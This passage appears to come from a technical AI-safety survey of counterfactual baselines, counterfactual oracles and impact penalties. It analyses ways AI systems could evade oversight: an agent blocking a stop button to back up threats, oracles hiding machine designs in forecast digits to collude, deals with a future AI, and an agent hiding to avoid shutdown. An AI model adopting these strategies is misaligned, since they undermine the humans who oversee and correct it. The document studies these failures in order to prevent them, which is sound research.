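where the sum runs over all the states s in which the world might have started. If R₀ is the reward function meant for X and R₁ the one meant for its absence, the agent receives P(Y | h)R₀ + (1 − P(Y | h))R₁ at the end.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if its expected probability, from any history onward, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Y meets this condition. P(X | s, π₀) is the chance of X if the world starts in state s and the agent follows the default policy, so it doesn't depend on the agent's actual policy. P(s | h) is the probability, given the history h, that the world started in state s. The agent can gather evidence about s, but it can't expect that evidence to shift the probability in a direction it chooses. If a customer looks like an adult, the probability of Y might be 2/3. Asking for ID then raises it to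 1 two-thirds of the time and lowers it to 0 one-third of the time, so the expected probability is still 2/3.

Commitments made after the start fail for the same reason. Suppose the robot builds a machine that puts a wristband on everyone who walks in. The machine would be valuable under the original reward but worthless under the counterfactual one, because a robot that only asked for ID would never have built it. An earlier branch point defeated the contractor's demolition order in the same way.

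This protection depends on how far back the baseline starts. If the designers reset the baseline every evening, a machine built on Monday already exists when Tuesday begins, and asking everyone for ID on Tuesday doesn't remove it. A robot that cares on Monday about Tuesday's rewards would then have a reason to build the machine.

### Leaving people in control

The policy counterfactual also takes control away from people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent using it may ignore a real change to its reward function if nobody would have made that change under the default policy. People often correct an agent for something it has just done, which it might never have done under the default policy.

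Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual makes the reward depend on what actually happens. It replaces X in the reward with two unriggable events, one of which can happen only if X happens and the other only if X doesn't. In the bar example, the first event is a human checking a customer and finding valid ID, and the second is a human checking and finding none. Serving the customer gives a reward of 1 in the first case, -1 in the second, and 0 if no human checked.

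Suppose a customer who looks underage comes to the bar with a wristband. The robot doesn't know whether a human checked the customer, but if one did, the customer must be an adult, because the human would have removed a minor's wristband. Serving the drink can therefore earn reward but can't lose any, so the robot serves it. For the opposite reason, it refuses customers without wristbands. But it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands at the door, because a human corrects every mistake in the cases that count, so it assesses customers honestly there.

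Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that this works in general, provided each substitute event is statistically independent of the reward attached to it. Once X is certain, the agent maximizes the reward meant for X, and once X is impossible, it maximizes the other reward. The drawback is that the robot plans its bar service as if a human had checked everyone, and would bet its bar rewards on that at any odds. Taylor's agent with the hidden button mechanism had a similar weakness.

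### Learning a reward without influencing it

An agent can manipulate an unriggable event without changing its average probability. Suppose a household robot expects its owner to tell it this evening to either cook or tidy, and considers both equally likely. If the robot tosses a coin now and treats the result as its instruction, the two tasks are still equally likely, but the owner no longer gets to choose.

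*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that swaps its reward functions to its own advantage. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays chess as White or Black, and it earns a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns 1 if its side loses. The chance that it will want White to win is one-half either way, so the swap introduces no bias. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

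Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function and μ is an environment the agent might be in.

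The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, which has a reward of 10, or a doctor, which has a reward of 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because both careers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks. But it is not uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the process is riggable. The child would ask the mother even if asking her reduced the reward for either career by 1, because becoming a banker would still give 9, compared with 1 for asking the father and becoming a doctor.

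Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if its result depends on what a default policy would have caused. For example, an agent told to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope in an hour can write that goal itself. If it must instead pursue the goal that would have been there had nobody switched it on, writing in the envelope doesn't change its goal. Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid where an agent can walk to either parent, or to money or a stethoscope, which represent two careers, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. The default policy is to ask the mother, so her answer determines the correct reward. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches and gives both careers equal weight until then.

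| What the parents would say | Counterfactual agent's reward | Standard agent's reward | Standard agent's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both doctor | 0.9 | −0.1 | 4.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 2.45 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows. When both parents would say doctor, it avoids them and takes the money, because their answer would make the money worthless. In the last case, it asks the father, who is closer.

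The counterfactual agent may still use unpleasant means to get information. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The agent can't choose the answer, but it can gain by learning it sooner.

### Removing a causal path

A more general approach starts from a diagram of causes and effects, with arrows running from the agent's decision to the things it affects and on to its utility. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable X if changing how its decision affects X, with everything else held fixed, would change its expected utility. The incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and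 Impact* (2020), gave the same test for what it called a control incentive.

A system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks may gain by making the user more predictable, because the posts change the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks. Everitt and Carey propose instead rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the new opinions no longer affect the reward.

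Farquhar, Carey and Everitt turned this remedy into a general objective in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a part of the world delicate if designers find it hard to write a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by manipulating it. Let Z be the delicate part and ā a default action. The agent scores each action a by the reward it would bring if Z developed as it would have after ā. Armstrong's counterfactual rewards are a special case in which the reward function itself is delicate.

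In one example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets the reward of 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so it values the short way at nothing and takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

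Here every decision has its own branch point. The robot still gains nothing by building a machine to push the person later, because the calculation keeps the person on the path while the robot decides whether to build it. But if the machine exists for some other reason and has already pushed the person, the robot takes advantage of the result.

### Influence without an incentive

Armstrong and Gorman objected in 2021 that an agent may systematically influence something it has no incentive to control. For example, a mobile game sells two equally good weapons, a longsword and a more expensive mace. If its matching system pits a new player against a strong opponent with a mace, the newcomer comes to overrate maces and buys one. To discourage this, the designers reward the system for what the newcomer would have bought based on their original opinion of the weapons.

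The match also teaches the newcomer how to fight with a mace. In all the system's data, the players who learn this skill are the same ones who overrate the mace, so nobody can tell from the data which change makes them buy it. If the system attributes the purchase to skill, it predicts that the newcomer would buy a mace even if their opinion of it had not changed. It then keeps choosing opponents with maces, as it did before the designers removed the path through opinion from the diagram.

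Defenders of the approach reply that removing an agent's incentive to influence something was never meant to guarantee that the agent would not influence it. An instrumental control incentive concerns what an agent uses as a means, and *Agent Incentives* explicitly excludes side effects from the definition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes these incentives from intentions, which concern an agent's actual reasons for choosing its policy. For safety, Farquhar and colleagues also require the delicate part of the world to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already meet influences from many directions, but concede that stability is hard to prove.

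Their own experiment, a simulated recommendation system whose users grow fonder of whatever they see, shows what happens without it. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The reply is less satisfying for the mobile game, where the system acts exactly as a manipulator would. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines a broader impact incentive that covers influence as a side effect as well as a means.

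### Planning in a world without a stop button

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) applies a similar idea to shutdown. The agent learns a model of the real world, then makes a copy of the model in which pressing the stop button doesn't stop the agent. It works out the best action in this "planning world" and performs that action in the real one, where the button works. Since a press doesn't reduce its reward in the planning world, the agent has no direct reason to prevent one.

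The agent may have an indirect reason to block the button if it can make threats. Holtman imagines an agent that wants paperclips and considers threatening to kill everyone unless they help make them. The planning world contains realistic people, who are more likely to give in if the agent has already blocked their access to the button. The best plan may therefore begin by blocking the button, even though the button does nothing in the planning world. The agent gains from how people respond to its threat, as Schelling's driver did.

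Holtman's design also has two automatic stops, one after a fixed time and one when the agent expects to achieve more than a set limit. A coercion plan that is almost certain to succeed might trigger the second stop before the agent acts. If the plan is only fairly likely to succeed, people have to notice what the agent is doing and press the button in time.

### What can still move the baseline

The proof that a policy counterfactual is unriggable assumes that the agent's policy does not affect how the world starts. This assumption fails if somebody predicts the policy beforehand. Suppose an owner writes a robot's task in an envelope, and the robot gets 10 for cooking and 1 for tidying. Its reward depends on what she would have written if it had done nothing since she switched it on. Before switching it on, she reads its program and finds that it will smash the dishes if she writes "tidying".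 She writes "cooking", and she would have done so even if the robot had done nothing once switched on, because she had already made her prediction.

Like the contractor whose employer could predict him, the robot has a reason to adopt this threat if it follows functional decision theory, and it needs no commitment device to do so. If it follows causal decision theory, it has no such reason once it is running, because the owner has already read its program.

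The guarantees that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give for counterfactual rewards assume that the agent's reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. But people may also read the function while the agent is running, and the agent may then want to change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The change would be a commitment device, and the agent would gain from how people respond to it even though its counterfactual reward stays the same.

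The default policy can also be bad. If the wristband robot's default were to refuse everyone, only adults whom a human happened to check would have wristbands. The probability of Y would never exceed 1%, so the robot would serve nobody. If the default were to give everyone a wristband, even a minor would have a 99% chance of keeping it, so the robot would serve everyone. Y is unriggable in both cases. The designers must also choose the default independently of what the agent does. If they based it on the agent's behaviour last month, the agent could have acted then in whatever way would help it now.

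The baseline's accuracy depends on the model used to calculate it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of the world. If it doesn't, they recommend calculating the counterfactual with the agent's own model, which keeps the agent from expecting to gain by manipulation but may give the wrong baseline. In Holtman's design, if the planning world is mistaken, an action that looks harmless there could damage the real stop button.

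More data doesn't always identify the baseline. Suppose the owner tosses a coin in the evening to decide what to write. In one model, the toss is random when it happens, so the chance that she would have written "cooking" stays at 50% even after the robot sees the coin land. In another, the result is settled from the start, so the chance moves to 0% or 100%. Both models fit everything the robot could ever observe, so the designers have to decide which baseline they mean. Path-specific objectives have a related difficulty, because they combine the agent's real action with a delicate state from a history in which it acted differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't measure such effects beyond a single time step, although a simulation can.

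## The counterfactual oracle: answering as if nobody will read the answer

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer, so it has a reason to predict its counterfactual baseline, which is what would happen if nobody read the answer. A lone oracle can't change this baseline by manipulating its readers, but two oracles can change it for each other because people usually still read one oracle's answer when the other's is hidden.

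### Self-fulfilling predictions

An AI that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on its answers. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, focuses on forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict, and so make themselves true or false.

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, publishing a forecast of p makes the real probability of a run

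f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, meaning they remain correct after people have read them. The depositors would much prefer 10%, but accuracy alone gives the AI no reason to choose it.

Proper scoring rules don't solve this. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the highest average score by reporting its real beliefs, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. The quadratic rule, for example, gives a score of 2r − r² − (1 − r)², where r is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.82 on average. But the AI can score 0.892 on average by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the real probability to 94.6%. The best-scoring forecast therefore makes a run very likely and still overstates its probability. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every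 strictly proper rule sometimes rewards a forecast that isn't a fixed point, even when exactly one fixed point exists.

The danger grows if the AI cares about its accuracy over many questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that making the world more predictable might be a good strategy for such an AI.

### Erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to score an oracle only when it has no readers. With a small probability, say 1%, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system stores the answer, waits to see what happens and scores it. The other 99% of the time, the oracle receives 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read its answer. The reward is

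R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if the erasure E occurs and 0 otherwise.

With the scoring rule S = −(F − o)², the expected reward is

−P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − o)²].

An ordinary oracle could raise its score by choosing an answer that makes F less variable. A counterfactual oracle's answer can't affect the variance or the mean of F, because both are conditional on erasure, when nobody reads the answer. It can raise its score only by bringing its answer closer to the mean, so it reports E[F | E], the value of F it expects given erasure.

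Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that the oracle could be arbitrarily intelligent, and that some answer would persuade people to release it and let it collect the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from it, because by the time anyone reads the answer, the oracle has already received a reward of 0 and shut down. This assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scorer, and that the erasure is an unriggable event, meaning the oracle can't tamper with the random draw that decides it.

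*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the second has an arrow leading to the oracle's reward. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in machine learning terms, as a system that keeps answering new questions but trains only on a random few of them.

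Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount. If investors and customers saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company whose fixed amount was 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts nobody saw, but companies earned 30% more than it predicted when the forecasts were published.

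Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, since anyone who asks the question intends to read the answer. This is a serious drawback for a founder who wants to know whether her startup will succeed, but it matters less for warnings. A factory owner wants to know whether his factory would burn down without a warning, so that he can prevent the fire.

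The design also limits which questions people can ask. An oracle can't usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work unless somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the answer. Users also lose an answer with each erasure. In Holtman's version, erasures happen only in the planning world, the altered model in which the agent plans its actions, so people can read every real answer. The oracle then depends on how accurately the model represents what would happen if nobody read the answer.

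The guarantee also covers only one question at a time. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle that maximizes its total score across questions can use its current answers to get easier questions later. It earns no score for answers people read, but those answers can still influence what they ask next.

### Exchanges between oracles

Suppose oracles A and B answer different questions, and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being hidden. A can earn a reward only when its own answer is hidden. In 99% of those cases, people read B's answer, so B can influence the world in which A gets its score. A can do the same for B when B's answer is hidden.

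B could encode the design of a powerful machine in the last digits of its forecast, in a way that leads its readers to build the machine. The machine would then make A's hidden forecast come true. People build it only when they read B's answer, and B's reward is 0 in those cases anyway, so B loses only a little accuracy from altering the digits.

Suppose an honest forecast scores 0.80 on average and an altered one scores 0.79, out of a maximum of 1. The table shows A's average score when its answer is hidden.

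| A's forecast | B is honest | B's machine always helps A | B's machine helps A only if A's forecast is altered too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.9980 | 0.0080 |
| Altered | 0.79 | 0.9979 | 0.9979 |

If the machine always helps, A does best by accepting the favour and staying honest. B is in the same position, so two oracles that follow causal decision theory both stay honest and score 0.80. Each would score 0.9979 if both altered their forecasts, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two oracles that run the same procedure and follow functional decision theory both alter their forecasts, because each treats its choice as determining the other's.

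Users aren't protected if only A follows causal decision theory. Suppose B follows functional decision theory and A can read B's program. Before A answers, B commits to an altered forecast containing the design of a machine that checks A's hidden answer. If A altered its forecast too, the machine makes A's forecast come true. Otherwise, it makes A score 0. A can't change B's commitment, so it can expect a score of 0.0080 if it leaves its forecast unaltered and 0.9979 if it alters it, and it alters it. B's own score rises from 0.80 to 0.9979 if the machine in A's forecast works the same way. With both forecasts altered, people read at least one of them in 9,999 rounds out of 10,000.

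B could also answer second and copy whatever A did, provided A can foresee this. Two causal oracles are safer, because neither will start the exchange. But if both machines check for altered forecasts, altering is the best reply to altering, so even two causal oracles would alter their forecasts if each expected the other to.

Using a single erasure for both oracles removes the incentive. A then never earns a reward when people have read B's answer, so altering its forecast only lowers its score from 0.80 to 0.79. But this requires the owners of all the oracles to share one random draw, and a rival company may not agree to that.

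Limiting what oracles can say doesn't necessarily stop them from cooperating. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of safe answers and is rewarded in the world where people read its answer. Suppose five bits are too few for a dangerous message but ten are enough. One oracle could give the first five bits and a second could give the rest. Even causal oracles would do this if they answered in turn and the finished message led people to release both. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend scoring each oracle and shutting it down before asking the next.

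### An oracle that rejects every deal

One proposed repair is the anti-FDT agent, named after functional decision theory (FDT). The oracle first supposes that its decision procedure gives a default answer, such as a blank page, wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. It works out how everyone else would then behave. Holding that behaviour fixed, it chooses its real answer by causal reasoning. In symbols, if o₀ is the default, it chooses the answer o that maximizes

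E[R | do(procedure gives o₀), do(answer = o)].

Suppose A works this way. If A's procedure produced a blank page, B would gain nothing by altering its forecast, so A assumes B will be honest. A's best reply is then an honest forecast, which scores 0.80 instead of 0.79. B can predict this, so it stays honest too.

The repair fails if B's behaviour is fixed, or looks fixed. Suppose an earlier agent built B to alter its forecast whatever A does. A blank page from A would not change what B does, so A again compares 0.0080 with 0.9979 and joins in. This gives B a reason to appear hard-wired and an earlier agent a reason to hard-wire it. To resist, A would have to work out that the earlier agent designed B with A in mind, and ask what that agent would have built if A's procedure gave only blank pages. Otherwise, B works like the contractor's demolition order, which was already in place when the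 counterfactual began.

The anti-FDT agent also does badly in many ordinary games. It defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. If two copies would both gain by switching to a better project, but only if both switch, each assumes the other will stick with the default, so neither switches. The choice of default therefore matters a lot. If the default in the oracle example were an altered forecast, A could alter its forecast just because that was the default.

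A good predictor can also exploit the agent. Suppose agent A and predictor B each choose heads or tails, and A wins if they match. If A's default is heads, it expects B to choose tails, so it chooses tails too. B foresees this and chooses heads, and A loses every time. An agent that refuses all deals acts on wrong predictions of how others will respond.

Because of these losses, an anti-FDT agent that could build a successor would build one that can make deals. The designers would have to prevent this and make sure training doesn't gradually replace the decision rule.

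The oracle must also be able to tell whether it is the real system or a copy in somebody's simulation. If it can't, even causal reasoning favors the policy that is best for all its copies, and deals become attractive again. Instructing it to assume that it is the oracle in this particular box isn't enough, because a simulation could contain the same instruction. The assumption would have to be part of how the oracle forms its beliefs, which is hard to guarantee in a trained neural network.

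### Deals with an AI that does not exist yet

A counterfactual oracle could also make a deal with a future AI. Suppose an oracle predicts the price of wheat in two days, and a dangerous AI will take control of the world tomorrow. If an erasure hides the oracle's answer, the AI can still set the price of wheat to match it. The AI could commit to doing this for any oracle whose answer would have led its readers to build the AI sooner. With a 1% chance of erasure, the AI has to set the price in one case out of a hundred and gains an earlier start in the rest.

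The oracle needs only causal reasoning to accept the deal, because the AI's help comes later and depends on the answer. The AI needs something closer to functional decision theory, because by the time it has to help, the answer is already hidden and helping gains it nothing.

If the first oracle's answer would bring the AI into existence today, an oracle that made a two-day prediction yesterday could make the same deal and lead people to build the AI even sooner. A chain of such deals can only hasten an AI that would have existed anyway, whereas two oracles running together might bring about one that otherwise wouldn't exist.

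The chain breaks if everyone agrees on a date that no oracle's prediction period may cross, as long as no dangerous AI appears before then. Shorter prediction periods also help, since they give the AI less time to take control and deliver the reward. Another option is to score an oracle only when erasures have hidden every answer that any oracle gave during the scored oracle's prediction period, which requires a complete list of the world's oracles.

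### Failures that need no bargain

An erasure leaves people without the answer they wanted, so they may ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle is supposed to predict what would happen if nobody read either answer, E[F | E₁, E₂]. If people always ask again, it learns to predict E[F | E₁] instead, which includes their reaction to the second answer.

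The company that would earn 6 by itself earns 7.8 if its investors read a second oracle's forecast of 6, so the first oracle learns to predict 7.8. If they read 7.8 the next time, the company earns 8.88. The forecasts keep rising towards 10.5, the only forecast that comes true when people read it. Rubi and Johannes note that asking one oracle the same question repeatedly, perhaps in different words, can cause the same problem.

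They also describe two counterfactual oracles, one at OpenAI and one at DeepMind, that predict the price of semiconductors. Each answers as if nobody will see its own forecast but people will see the other's. If one predicts anything other than a fixed point, the other has a reason to predict something different, so they can only settle on a fixed point.

Counterfactual oracles that respond to each other's forecasts can be disastrous for a bank. Suppose there would be a 65% chance of a run if nobody published a forecast. One oracle would predict 65%. A second, expecting depositors to read that forecast, would predict 66%. If they keep responding to each other, their forecasts climb to about 90%, and the run becomes that likely. If the chance without a forecast were 20%, the forecasts would fall to about 10%. Neither oracle tries to manipulate anyone, and both correctly predict what would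 happen if their own answers stayed hidden.

A more distant counterfactual doesn't necessarily help. If an oracle predicts a world in which it doesn't exist, people in that world may build another oracle and ask it the same question. The designers could suppose that no oracles can exist, but then they couldn't collect training data from such a world. They would also have to decide what counts as an oracle, since human forecasters can make self-fulfilling predictions too. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the oracle in the counterfactual with a simpler one that gives fixed probabilities. That keeps the imagined world closer to ours, as long as the oracle can't influence the choice of its replacement.

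### Making oracles compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) instead scores oracles in the world where people do read their answers. Each oracle predicts what would happen under every action its user might take, and the user then chooses an action. Since each prediction is conditional on a particular action, it can't make itself come true by changing what the user does.

A single oracle can still influence the choice. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance, and the oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the oracle is honest, the user chooses the first action and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first action has only a 20% chance of success, the user chooses the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the oracle's expected score rises to −0.56.

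Hudson removes this incentive by making at least two oracles compete. If there are n oracles and the user chooses action a, oracle i receives

s(pᵢ, a) − the average of s(pⱼ, a) over the other n − 1 oracles,

where s(pᵢ, a) is its ordinary score for predicting the outcome of a. The scores always add up to zero. The user takes the action with the most promising forecast from any oracle. If both oracles lie about the first action, the user takes the second and both score 0. But either could then tell the truth about the first action, which the user would take, and expect to win 0.22 from the other. The lie therefore can't last.

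Hudson also gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A single predictor scores best by reporting exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and 90% of them die. Two competing predictors would honestly report the risks with and without extra care, and the unit could then choose extra care.

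Hudson proved that when all the oracles know the true probabilities, the user takes the best action in every equilibrium, where no oracle can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson also tested the method on small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A network trained without competition learned to steer the user towards predictable actions, and its overall accuracy fell. When networks competed, both their accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Competition between two slightly different versions of a network also removed manipulation the network had already learned, and did so faster than just removing the incentive to manipulate.

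This method prevents the exchange between A and B, because two oracles whose scores add up to zero can't both gain. But with three oracles, two might gain at the expense of the third. Under functional decision theory, an oracle paired with a perfect copy of itself treats its own answer as fixing the copy's, so it expects a score of 0 whatever it predicts. It then has no reason to be accurate, and even a small outside bribe could change its answer.

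The proof doesn't cover oracles with different information, although the networks in the experiment became more accurate despite disagreeing slightly. The user must also describe the possible actions in enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, an oracle can still affect what she orders. Hudson shows that a user can search a very long list of actions by comparing groups of them, and that the number of comparisons grows only as the logarithm of the list's length.

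### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims for a predictor that is never rewarded for its influence. It proposes training a system on a fixed set of data to estimate how probable each statement is given that data. Nothing that happens after the system answers a question can affect its training in that run. Later results may enter the data for a future version, but only as ordinary observations.

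The Predictor can still be asked about the effects of its own answers. It treats publishing a forecast as an intervention, so a forecast q stays true after publication if

q = Q(event | do(publish q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. For the bank, 10%, 60% and 90% all pass this test. A separate program chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. In this case it would publish 10%. That meets Heitzig's objection, since the answer describes the world in which people have read it.

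Bengio and colleagues also proved that the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Their proof doesn't show how small R and C are, but they argue that R is small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards such errors for their consequences.

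Another oracle has less to offer the Predictor under this design, because the Predictor has no reward that depends on hidden answers. But the result covers only a single Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave groups of Predictors to future work. Removing rewards may not be enough, since the two bank oracles reached 90% even though neither had a goal.

Heitzig would also remove the oracle's choice between self-fulfilling forecasts by having it report a range that a rule fully determines. If a higher forecast never makes the event less likely, and people react to a range much as they would to some number within it, the range lies between the event's probability when the oracle gives no answer and the fixed point that repeated questions would reach. For the bank, the range would be 10% to 20% if a run had a 20% chance without a forecast, and 65% to 90% if it had a 65% chance.

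One end of this range is still a counterfactual baseline. Suppose the chance without a forecast is 20%, and a group of depositors commits to withdrawing its money if the oracle gives no forecast, which raises that chance to 65%. The oracle does give one, so the promise never requires them to withdraw, but the published range has moved from 10–20% to 65–90%.

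## Relative reachability and attainable utility, measured against a world where the agent never acted

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. The agent compares the state it has produced with a counterfactual baseline, usually the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. As with the policy counterfactual, nothing the agent builds after the start can change this baseline. But two of the best-known penalties, relative reachability and attainable utility, also depend on a second hypothetical, which is what the agent could do from its current state. The agent can change this second hypothetical by restricting its own future actions.

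### Two ways to measure deviation

Designers want a penalty that works without a list of everything the agent should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave two examples. A robot that takes the shortest path across a room may break a vase that stands in the way, and a robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs. A rule against irreversible actions would forbid both. A penalty can discourage the first and allow the second, because making the omelette earns a large reward and saving a few steps earns a small one. At each step the agent receives

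r(s, a) − β × d(s, s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent's action leads to, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure and β is the weight of the penalty. With the inaction baseline, s′ is the state the world would be in had the agent taken only noops since the start. This baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work.

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that this reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. Their own measure, relative reachability, averages over all the states of the world:

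d_RR(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

Here N is the number of states, and reach(s, x) is the reachability of state x from state s, which equals γⁿ if the quickest route takes n steps and 0 if there is no route. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a set of M auxiliary rewards, which the agent isn't trying to earn. Attainable utility is the average change in how well it could earn them:

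d_AU(s, s′) = (1/M) × Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|,

where Vᵢ(s) is the most the agent could expect of auxiliary reward i, starting from s, if it pursued nothing else. Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing, so that multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten makes no difference.

Suppose a world has only three states: a vase is on a shelf, on a table or broken. In one step, a robot can move the vase between the shelf and the table or break it by knocking it off the table, and nobody can mend it. The vase starts on the shelf and would have stayed there if the robot had never acted. Let γ be 0.9, and let each of three auxiliary rewards give 1 the first time the vase is in a particular state. Each V then equals the reachability of the corresponding state.

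| Where the vase is | Reachability of shelf, table and broken | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the shelf (baseline) | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| On the table | 0.9, 1, 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Broken | 0, 0, 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Both measures penalize breaking the vase far more than moving it. Their penalties for moving it to the table differ because the move makes one state harder to reach and two easier. Relative reachability counts only the loss of 0.1 for the shelf, which gives a penalty of 0.1/3. Attainable utility also counts the gains of 0.1 for the table and 0.09 for the broken vase.

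Krakovna and colleagues showed that both measures have the general form Σ w × f(V(s′) − V(s)), where w is a weight and f determines which changes are penalized. In relative reachability, f ignores gains, while in attainable utility it takes the absolute value. Designers can choose f separately from choosing between states and rewards, so relative reachability could be modified to penalize gains, or attainable utility to ignore them.

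### Why gains in ability cost something

Turner and colleagues penalize the agent for gains in ability as well as losses because they want people to be able to correct it. Suppose the designers will shut the agent down if it does nothing. It can't earn any of the auxiliary rewards once it is shut down, so hiding in the factory raises its ability to earn all of them. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

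*Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner's original account of the idea, argues that an agent that suddenly gets better at many unrelated goals has probably gained power, because power makes almost any goal easier to achieve. The designers don't need to know which goals matter. Turner and colleagues chose their auxiliary rewards at random and found that five were enough to prevent side effects in a small grid.

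The same account compares attainable utility to how much more money someone could get within a year by acting as well as possible, rather than how much they already have. But what people could get depends on what they are free to do. If a woman signs her fortune over to a trust with fixed instructions, she can no longer spend it, although the trust may go on buying exactly what she wanted.

### The short corridor and the long one

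*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) uses this to argue against penalties on power. Its main example is a robot, A, in a small grid. A earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. Reaching the button after n turns is worth γⁿ, and γ can again be 0.9. A can get there in 9 turns by a short corridor or in 28 by a long one.

A red button lies beside the short corridor, 8 turns from where A starts. The only auxiliary reward gives 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button. Stepping on it represents something the designers don't want A to be able to do. A one-way door beside the blue button stops robots from coming back along the short corridor.

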